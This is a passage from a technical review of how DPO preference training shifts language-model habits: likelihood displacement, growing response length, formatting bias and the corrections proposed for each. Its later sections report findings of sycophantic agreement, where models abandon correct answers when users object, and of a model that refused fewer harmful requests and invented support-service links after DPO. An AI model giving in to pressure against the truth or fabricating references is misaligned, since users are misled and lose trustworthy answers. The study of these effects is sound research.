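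Other evidence suggests that squeezing has a modest effect on habits in ordinary training. Bhalla and colleagues found that the preference data accounted for most of the change in habits under DPO. If squeezing had strongly affected habits regardless of the data, the data would have explained less of the change. Squeezing could still have strengthened habits that the data already favoured, and their analysis would not have separated the two effects.

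### Two accounts of the destination

In both explanations, training against a rejected response has side effects, but they differ on which preference pairs are risky and which responses gain probability.

| | Embedding similarity | Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the strongest effect | The model represents both responses similarly | The rejected response is improbable under the policy |
| Tokens that gain | Those aligned with the chosen-minus-rejected direction | The token that was already most probable |
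| Effect on a habit of the SFT model | Growth or decline, depending on the pair | Growth |
| On-policy pairs | Harmful if the two responses are alike | Helpful |

Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues, and both mechanisms can operate in the same training run. The example with free logits gives each token an independent direction, so it excludes similarity between tokens. A real network has both similar tokens and very uneven probabilities.

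The refusal experiment fits the similarity account better. Its pairs were on-policy, yet displacement was severe and the models' majority behaviour declined. In a comparison run, Razin and colleagues used responses from a range of other models, labelled by human raters. The chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop, so off-policy data does not always cause displacement. However, the squeezing account predicts the rise in the probability of the most likely tokens in Ren and Sutherland's runs, which similarity alone does not.

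An experiment on style could distinguish the squeezing account from the similarity account. It would train on off-policy pairs with low CHES scores and improbable rejected responses, then count phrases that are common in the SFT model's output but absent from the data. The squeezing account predicts that these phrases become more frequent, while the similarity account predicts little displacement of any kind.

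### Remedies that change the loss

Several remedies reward the probability of the chosen response directly, in addition to the margin. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin in the loss when the policy gives the chosen response less probability than the reference model does. The penalty grows with the shortfall and is zero if there is none. A simpler remedy adds the supervised loss on the chosen response, −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. (ORPO, which has no reference model, also contains such a likelihood term.)

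Both remedies also affect habits that the two responses share. A common opening cancels in the DPO margin, but it still contributes to the probability of the chosen response. With an added likelihood term, training pushes the opening towards its frequency in the chosen responses, even if every rejected response has it too. The policy therefore picks up the style of whichever model wrote the chosen responses. If that was the SFT model, the term reinforces habits the policy already has. DPO-Positive acts only on chosen responses whose probability has fallen below the reference model's, so it should mostly restore the reference model's habits.

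These effects on style are predictions. The bold-section experiment supports the one about the likelihood term, because supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards the number of sections in its training responses, while DPO on pairs without contrast did not. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the push against the rejected response. They multiply its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

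loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − f β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step from the same weights, one step with this loss changes the log-probability of the chosen response by an amount proportional to 1 − f and to the dot product of the two responses' gradients. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, that product was positive on 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so lowering the probability of the rejected response usually lowers that of the chosen one too. A smaller f also shrinks the margin between the responses. They therefore recommend values close to 1, and report better results than DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

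DPO-Shift also stops shared habits from cancelling out. If both responses start with the same opening, and its log-probability has risen by s nats since training began, the opening adds β(1 − f)s to the quantity inside σ, so making it more probable lowers the loss. With β = 0.1 and f = 0.95, a rise of one nat adds only 0.005, but the effect has the same sign in every pair whose responses share the opening.

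Yang and colleagues quote a pair from UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected responses are both the word "Female." Under DPO this pair always has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient, so it cannot cause displacement, whereas under DPO-Shift it raises the probability of that answer. Their other example, two nearly identical sentences about a man who takes a coke from a cooler, is a more plausible cause of displacement under DPO.

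### When the chosen response should lose probability

Raising the probability of the chosen response is a mistake if the model already writes better ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) estimates that about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method, anchored preference optimisation (APO), lets the developer decide how the absolute probabilities move. One version raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Another, for models already better than their data, lowers both but lowers the rejected one more.

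The choice affects style in the same way. The version that raises the probability of chosen responses should bring the policy closer to the style of whoever wrote them. The version that lowers it should keep the policy from adopting that style, but doesn't determine which other responses gain probability, so the questions about squeezing and similarity apply here too.

### Remedies that change the data or the starting point

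Razin and colleagues prefer to filter the data. In the refusal experiment they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after normalising for length to avoid favouring pairs with long chosen responses. This raised refusal rates more than the added likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Most of the removed pairs had two responses of the same type. Such a filter should therefore also increase the share of pairs whose responses differ in a given habit, at least where the habit shows clearly in the model's embeddings.

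Filtering out similar pairs seems to conflict with the APO paper, which recommends pairs that differ in as few respects as possible so that the model has fewer accidental differences to learn from. That advice is sound for keeping unwanted habits out, but such pairs look like the ones that cause displacement. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because CHES predicted displacement and edit distance did not. A model can represent two texts quite differently even when they differ in only a few words.

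Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy pairs address squeezing, because a rejected response that the model wrote itself is seldom improbable. They didn't test this, and the refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs can still go badly wrong. They did test fine-tuning on both responses before DPO, which also makes the rejected responses less improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The other tracked responses lost probability more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. The method has a drawback for style, because it first teaches the model the habits of the rejected responses and then relies on DPO to remove them.

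As of 2026, researchers have not settled on one remedy for displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective behind DPO with another f-divergence. An f-divergence averages a function f(t) over the reference model's responses, where t is the ratio of policy probability to reference probability. The paper proves that a method can resist displacement only if f does not reach its minimum below t = 1, though nobody has yet proved that this condition is sufficient. The KL divergence in its usual form fails the condition because f(t) = t log t has its minimum at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. The paper's method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, although the main evaluation covers one model and one dataset.

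*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and trains on the data in a planned order. The paper reports that MixDPO consistently outperformed DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also keep pairs with very similar responses, but use them only as comparison signals about an underlying objective instead of training directly on their margin.

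## Why responses grow longer

Researchers have measured length more often than any other stylistic habit under DPO, because a script can count it in any response. Responses usually grow longer. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained six models on UltraFeedback, and the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 became between 8% and 41% longer. However, one of the six, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote shorter answers after DPO on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

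There are three proposed explanations for why responses grow longer. Raters may prefer longer answers, the loss adds up log-ratios over tokens and so may favour long responses, and training lowers the probability of the token that ends a response. More than one can be true, and the proposed corrections address different ones.

### A small preference in the data

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied two sets of human judgements. In the HH-RLHF dialogues, chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on these pairs, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. A smaller β gave longer answers.

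The odds rule magnifies a gap of three or four tokens into a much larger increase in length. Suppose the reward rises by c with each token, and the reference model's lengths for a given prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s². If c is small and the pairs have the same spread of lengths, chosen responses will be longer than rejected ones by about c × s² tokens on average. The best policy's mean length exceeds the reference model's by c × s²/β, so the expected growth is the gap in the data divided by β. At β = 0.1, that is 27 tokens for the summaries and 39 for the dialogues. The growth is larger if the lengths have a long upper tail, as those in HH-RLHF do.

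So raters' mild taste for length could account for growth of roughly the observed size. A correction that Park and colleagues tested gives some reason for doubt, however. They subtract α units of reward for each token, which changes the loss to

loss = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) + α(n_w − n_l) )

where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. The method is usually called R-DPO. It gives less weight to pairs in which the longer response won and more to those in which the shorter one did.

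With α = 0.01, a value used for HH-RLHF, and β = 0.1, the penalty divides the odds of an answer by about 150 for every 50 extra tokens. Unless the lengths of answers to one prompt vary by only about 20 tokens, this should far outweigh the raters' preference for longer answers, and the best policy would write much shorter answers than the SFT model. The regularised models wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model, so either training stopped far from the optimum, or something other than a learned preference for length also made the answers longer.

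*BA-DPO* found a similar mismatch on MultiPref, another set of human judgements. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length increase that DPO caused, so answers were still longer than before training, yet the trained policy now favoured the shorter response in held-out pairs. A model can thus prefer shorter responses and still write longer ones, perhaps because better content takes more space.

The penalty improved the trade-off between length and quality. In Park and colleagues' experiments, regularised models with a low β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on TL;DR. At equal β, the penalty made no significant difference to the win rate. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers, so these figures may understate the quality of the shorter ones.

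Ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate did not improve after that. The regularised run kept improving for two passes and ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO first learns to produce longer answers, which raises its win rate with the judge, at the expense of features that are harder to learn.

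More recent datasets can have much larger length gaps. In the unfiltered preference data for *Olmo 3*, the chosen response is at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs in which one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Length was an easy shortcut for telling chosen from rejected responses when the two models were Qwen or Gemma models, but not when they were OLMo 2 models.

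### Sums over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss itself favours longer responses. A response's implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios, one per token. In their account, this inflates the reward of a long chosen response, which then contributes more to the gradient, and makes the reward of a short one too low.

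Direct preference optimisation computes a response's reward by summing log-ratios over its tokens, but this sum alone may not explain why responses grow longer. At the first step of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the sum is zero at any length. Later, an inflated reward for the chosen response would lower the pair's gradient weight, which counts against this explanation. A long response contributes more terms to the gradient, but this applies to rejected responses as well as chosen ones.

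Likelihood displacement is a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, their log-probabilities have fallen by 20 and 10 nats, so the margin has shrunk by 10 nats. At β = 0.1, this raises the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.73. If the lengths are swapped, the margin grows by 10 nats and the weight falls to 0.27. Training then gives almost three times as much weight to the pair with the long chosen response, although the drop in log-probability had nothing to do with quality.

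Real shifts vary more from token to token. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that after DPO, most token log-ratios in a Llama 3.1 model lay between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, while the lowest in a response was typically near −10. A longer response has more tokens where such an outlier can occur.

To test their argument, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. Their own method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses in a pair.

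| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter response chosen | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The SFT model scored 49.7. DPO on the pairs with short chosen responses greatly damaged the model, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 37 to 6. The labels alone can't explain this, because SamPO used the same ones. A plausible reason is that when the rejected response is longer, lowering every token's probability reduces the DPO loss, so the loss doesn't discourage a general decline. When the chosen response is longer, the same decline raises the loss. The experiment is good evidence that summing over tokens can distort training, but it measured benchmark scores, not answer length.

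Liu, Bai and colleagues offer a different, less convincing derivation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the less probable one, usually the longer, has the larger derivative. But training changes the probabilities only through the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor that made the derivative large cancels. The gradients of the two log-probabilities therefore have equal and opposite coefficients in the gradient of the loss, whatever the lengths of the responses.

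Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward on the policy's own answers. They attribute this to exploitation outside the training distribution. Summing the log-ratio over tokens may also contribute. The average log-ratio on text sampled from the policy is a KL divergence, so it is positive wherever the policy and the reference model differ. Longer samples will therefore usually have larger totals, even if the policy has no preference for length. In the summarisation runs by Song and colleagues, the average was at least 1.3 nats per token, which at β = 0.1 would add at least 0.13 to the reward per token.

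### The token that ends a response

A language model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token. When Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model with several values of β, this token lost more log-probability than any other frequent token, and it lost more at smaller β. At β = 0.01, the value with the best win rate, the average answer was 75% longer than before training.

A modest drop in the log-odds of the end-of-sequence token can make responses much longer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of stopping at the end of each paragraph, so its responses average two paragraphs. If training lowers the log-odds of stopping by 1 nat, the probability falls to 27% and the average rises to 3.7 paragraphs.

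Every complete response contains exactly one end-of-sequence token, so each preference pair encourages that token once and discourages it once. When the chosen response is longer, training makes stopping less likely where the rejected response ended and more likely at the later point where the chosen one ended. Data with longer chosen responses will therefore discourage early stops, and Liu and colleagues interpret their finding as a learned preference for length.

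The end-of-sequence token might lose probability even when preferred and rejected answers are balanced in length. A model that has finished an answer often gives this token a probability near 1, which exposes it to the imbalance between pull and push that Ren and Sutherland describe. Training on pairs of equal length would show whether this contributes. Until someone runs that test, the token's falling probability is better evidence of how answers grow longer than of what causes the growth.

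### Does predictable text earn a higher reward?

Padding is unlikely to inflate the implicit reward merely because the reference model can easily predict it, since the reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Such inflation is nevertheless a common explanation for verbosity.

A 20-token filler sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 under the reference model has a log-probability of −2.1, while a dense sentence of the same length whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 has a log-probability of −24.1. If the policy assigns the same probabilities as the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, so adding either sentence to a response leaves its reward unchanged.

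Predictability also limits how much reward padding can gain later. Because no probability can exceed 1, the filler sentence's log-probability can rise at most 2.1 nats above its value under the reference model, compared with 24.1 nats for the dense sentence. At β = 0.1, the filler sentence can therefore gain at most 0.21 units of reward.

Padding has an advantage when probabilities fall. If training lowers the log-odds of every token by 0.5, the log-probability of the filler sentence falls by 1.3 nats and that of the dense one by 7.5. The padded response then has a higher reward than an equally long response full of content, though adding the filler still lowers its reward slightly.

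The cancellation fails if the policy and the reference model differ from the start. If the policy gives each filler token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the filler sentence adds 11.8 nats to the log-ratio before any training. The cancellation also fails without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and adding the filler sentence to the dense one raises that score from −1.20 to −0.65.

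### Corrections to the loss

The length penalty counters the raters' preference. Three other corrections change how tokens enter the sum:

- SamPO finds the length of the shorter response and draws that many tokens at random from each response. It adds up only their log-ratios.
- LD-DPO, the method of Liu, Bai and colleagues, keeps every token but multiplies the log-ratios beyond the shorter response's length by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO.
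- Length-normalised DPO divides each response's total log-ratio by its number of tokens.

Suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats. The policy has learned nothing about which response is better, so a loss free of length effects should not decrease.

| Loss | Value inside σ | Source of length growth addressed |
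|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | None |
| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 2.4 | Raters' preference |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | 0 on average | Sum over tokens |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, factor 0.5 | 0.2 | Sum over tokens, in part |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0 | Sum over tokens |

R-DPO has the highest value because the longer response won, and R-DPO gives such pairs little weight. None of the methods acts specifically on the end-of-sequence token. When a short response loses, the three methods that change the sum still make the policy less likely to stop where that response ended. If the data favour long responses, the policy can therefore still learn to stop later.

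Length normalisation changes the scale of β because it replaces a sum over tokens with an average. The earlier conversion of a β of 5 to about 0.017 holds only for responses of 300 tokens. The same β converts to 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.005 for 1,000, so the reference model constrains longer responses less.

Length normalisation also changes what the policy inherits from the reference model. When labels are evenly split, the standard loss is lowest if the two responses keep their odds under the reference model, whereas the normalised loss is lowest if their average log-ratios per token are equal. If both averages are −0.05, a 400-token response loses 20 nats and a 100-token response loses 5, so the odds shift towards the short response by 15 nats even though the labels don't favour it. If both averages are positive, the odds shift towards the long one. Since DPO tends to lower the probabilities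 of responses, normalisation should often favour shorter ones, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of chat models, adopted length-normalised DPO after a comparison on UltraFeedback. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 55.7. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 scored 55.2, and the normalised loss with β = 5 scored 57.3. However, standard DPO had only one run, with three passes over the data, while the normalised loss had six runs with different settings. The best of those six made one pass. With three passes and the same learning rate as standard DPO, the normalised loss scored 53.4. The results therefore support the chosen combination of loss and settings more strongly than they support normalisation alone, and they include no measurement of length.

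The final Tülu 3 models kept β = 5, as did the OLMo 2 run in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, but that value isn't universal. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) first tried SimPO's range for β, then got better results below it. Im and colleagues combine normalisation with a penalty that keeps the pair's total length-normalised probability near its value under the reference model. This also reduces displacement.

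### Comparisons of the corrections

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared several corrections on the same data. These are the average lengths in tokens and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one that they fine-tuned from the pretrained model and one that Meta had already trained to follow instructions:

| Training | Own SFT model: length | Own SFT model: win rate | Meta's model: length | Meta's model: win rate |
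|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| R-DPO | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.6% | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

LD-DPO had the best win rate in all six settings tested. But ten values of its factor were tried and only one value of the R-DPO penalty, so some of the lead may come from tuning. The best factor for Meta's model was 0.5. Ignoring the extra tokens completely gave worse results, which suggests that they carry information about quality as well as length.

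Compared with DPO, SamPO shortens responses in some experiments and lengthens them in others. In Lu and colleagues' own runs, it shortened the answers of a Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF from 250 tokens under DPO to 113, but lengthened its TL;DR summaries from 54 to 70. *BA-DPO* reports that the length increase on MultiPref was 38% larger under SamPO than under DPO for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 7% larger for one with 8 billion. SamPO corrects for the sum over tokens, so it can't be expected to shorten answers that are long mainly because raters prefer longer ones.

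Whether DPO lengthens responses can vary even with the same starting model and dataset. With Meta's Llama 3 model and UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues found no growth (421 tokens before and 422 after), while Liu, Bai and colleagues measured an increase of 21%.

Quality is harder to compare than length because automatic judges reward length too. For the larger model in *BA-DPO*, the judge's scores rose with answer length across the methods, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO. A correction that shortens answers may therefore score lower only because the answers are shorter. Developers may also accept a real loss of performance. *Olmo 3* applied length control during DPO and accepted some loss in exchange for much shorter answers, which its developers considered more usable and a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

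## Habits that come from the preference data

Any difference between chosen and rejected responses, not only length, can change the trained model's habits. If the chosen responses contain more bold type or emoji than the rejected ones, training can make these more common than they were in the reference model's responses.

### When two models write the pairs

Developers often take their preference pairs from other language models, which researchers call teachers. In the simplest arrangement, teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R writes every rejected one. Suppose someone sees two responses to the same prompt, a and b, without knowing who wrote which. If p_C and p_R are the teachers' probabilities, the chance that a is the chosen one is

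p_C(a|x) p_R(b|x) / [p_C(a|x) p_R(b|x) + p_C(b|x) p_R(a|x)]

This expression equals σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) if the reward is

r(x, y) = log [p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]

So the Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly, with this log-ratio as its reward. Inserting the reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]^(1/β)

which is the formula of Pan and colleagues for the case of two teachers.

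Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers contain bold type, and that bold type is independent of everything else in an answer. The best policy then has these rates:

| Bold type in C's answers | Bold type in R's answers | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 70% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 16% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 6% | 3% | 58% | 99.9% |

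If the rates of bold type are 60% for C and 30% for R, C's odds of using it are 3.5 times R's. At β = 1, the reference odds of 2:3 rise by that factor to 7:3. At β = 0.1, the factor is 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000.

If both teachers use bold type equally often, their rates cancel out and the trained model keeps the reference model's rate of 40%. If C's rate is 6% and R's is 3%, the trained model's rate rises above 40% because C uses bold type more often than R, even though C uses it far less often than the reference model.

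Real runs stop well short of these optima. At β = 0.1, the rates of 60% and 30% put the optimum 12.5 nats of log-odds above the starting point, and a run that covers a tenth of that distance ends at 70%. Two teachers also differ in thousands of other ways, and as the model learns any of them, the same pairs get less gradient weight. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

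### Formatting in common datasets

*From Lists to Emojis* counts formats in several preference datasets. The table gives the share of responses with each format:

| Dataset | Judge | Bold type, chosen / rejected | Lists, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| LMSYS Arena | Users | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |

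In UltraFeedback, the odds that a response contains a list are about 1.36 times as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones. By the formula, if the reference model uses lists in 30% of its responses, the trained model would use them in 37% at β = 1 and in about 90% at β = 0.1.

Such a gap doesn't show that the judge likes lists, since better answers may contain more of them. To separate these explanations, the researchers removed one format at a time from existing responses and compared 200 pairs of versions for each format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with lists 76% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

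*From Lists to Emojis* applies the same test to Zephyr-β, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its implicit reward favoured lists in exactly half of the pairs and bold type in only 37.5%, although both formats are more common in the chosen responses. It favoured exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, although these are slightly rarer in the chosen responses. The paper describes the result as consistent with the dataset's statistics, but that isn't true of the exclamation marks. A DPO model can evidently learn from such data without learning to reward a format in itself. Its list rate could still rise if it learns to write content that usually comes with lists.

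### A format bias from less than 1% of the data

Pairs that differ only in format have a much stronger effect. In another experiment, *From Lists to Emojis* deleted all UltraFeedback pairs containing a given format, then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in that format and the formatted one always won. It used this mixture to train a reward model, not the policy itself.

Adding list pairs that made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Even a 0.14% share raised it to 71.5%. Adding bold pairs at a 0.7% share raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

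The biased reward models then labelled data for DPO. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed a pair. DPO on these pairs made both formats more common. The reward models in these runs had been trained on a larger share of biased pairs, between 1.4% and 2.1%, so the figure of less than 1% applies to the reward model's bias, not to this increase in the policy's formatting.

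A further experiment started from a Llama 3 SFT model that used these formats less. One run did a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts. Another split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and each round used new answers and took the latest policy as the reference model. After one round, the second run's model used about as much formatting as the first run's final model, and by the end it used clearly more.

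The odds rule predicts such growth. If lists earn the same extra reward Δr in every round, each round multiplies the odds of a list by another factor of exp(Δr/β), because the new reference model already has the higher list rate. But each round also brought fresh data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the new reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains on fresh answers, produced more formatting than single-pass DPO too. But its KL coefficient started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a lower coefficient would also be expected to increase formatting.

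### Predicting changes before training

If differences within pairs cause a model's habits to change, a developer should be able to predict the changes from the data. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci, the data used to train Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They grouped features that often occur together into 814 clusters.

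For each pair, a feature was treated as present in a response if it was active on more than 1% of that response's tokens. A feature present only in the chosen response counted for that response, and one present only in the rejected response counted against the chosen one. Features present in both cancelled out, as a habit shared by both responses does in the DPO loss.

Across the whole dataset, the clusters that distinguished chosen from rejected responses included formatting, stock refusal phrases and a typical assistant tone. These differences predicted the changes from the SFT model to the DPO model well (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58). Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

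Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they show how well the data predict the model's behaviour on prompts like those in the training data. They are weaker evidence for other kinds of prompts.

The method also revealed unintended changes. Some chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than after SFT. DPO on Dolci also made the model more likely to invent links to support services.

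### Learning from a difference in quality

Half of the Olmo 3 pairs come from the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. They hypothesise that DPO can improve a model even if the chosen responses are no better than its own, as long as the rejected ones are worse.

One experiment used UltraFeedback, with the stronger models' answers removed, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of the Tülu 3 SFT model from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models,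 raised it to 63.0.

The two-teacher formula explains how this is possible, because it depends on the ratio between the teachers and not on the level of either. That ratio includes differences in style as well as skill. In delta learning, nobody judges the individual answers, and the larger model's answer is always labelled as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so in many of the others the trained model is pushed towards the larger model's style along with an answer that GPT-4o liked less.

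A gap between two teachers doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Geng and colleagues paired a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of 32 or 14 billion, DPO made the Tülu model worse. Both chosen and rejected responses fell in probability. The researchers suspect that training had made good behaviour less likely, since even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

### Agreement learned from neutral pairs

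*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a habit that is almost invisible in the preference pairs. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then followed each answer with a user objection such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections.

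In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO raised this rate from 12.5% to 31.6%, and it was 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. To find the source, the researchers retrained the SFT model in several ways:

| Training of the Olmo 3 SFT model | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta learning pairs | 38.1% |
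| DPO on delta learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3% |

The figure for the delta learning pairs is 35% in the paper's text and 38.1% in its table. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in those pairs, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%.

The run with reversed labels is the best evidence that the preference data caused the increase. It used the same prompts, responses, starting weights and reference model as the other run. Only the labels changed, and the rate fell below the SFT model's instead of rising.

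However, the reversed run also reduced accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of the model's answers didn't reach a letter within the 16-token limit. Blank and colleagues say that the model inherited a wordy style from the small teacher, but that teacher gave a letter every time on this test. The two-teacher formula can still amplify a habit that is rare in both teachers, because the ratio of two very small rates can be large. The wordiness could also be general damage from training towards a weak model.

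### Does the teachers' own sycophancy explain the rise?

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Each trained model's rate of sycophantic agreement correlated strongly (R² = 0.76) with log(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two teachers' own rates.

This measure comes from the reward log(p_C/p_R), but with a large simplification. The reward compares the probabilities of whole responses to the training prompts, whereas s_C and s_R are rates on a test with objections that hardly ever occur in the training data. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding that the formula makes plausible but doesn't imply.

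The teachers' size is a possible confounder, since larger models in the study were often more sycophantic. Two families include pairs that help to separate size from sycophancy:

| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
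| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 results support the sycophancy explanation. The smaller model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses gave the higher rate. The two Qwen3 teachers have nearly equal rates, so the log-ratio predicts hardly any effect. Yet the choice of teacher changed the trained model's rate by 18 points, in the opposite direction from the small gap between the teachers. Some other difference between the two Qwen models must also affect how often the trained model gives in.

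The pairs contain little sycophancy for the model to copy. Only 4% of them have more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none with a sycophantic reply. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge how much each response agreed with the user. Chosen responses agreed no more often than rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one in only 10.6% of cases, so on this point the labels discourage sycophancy.

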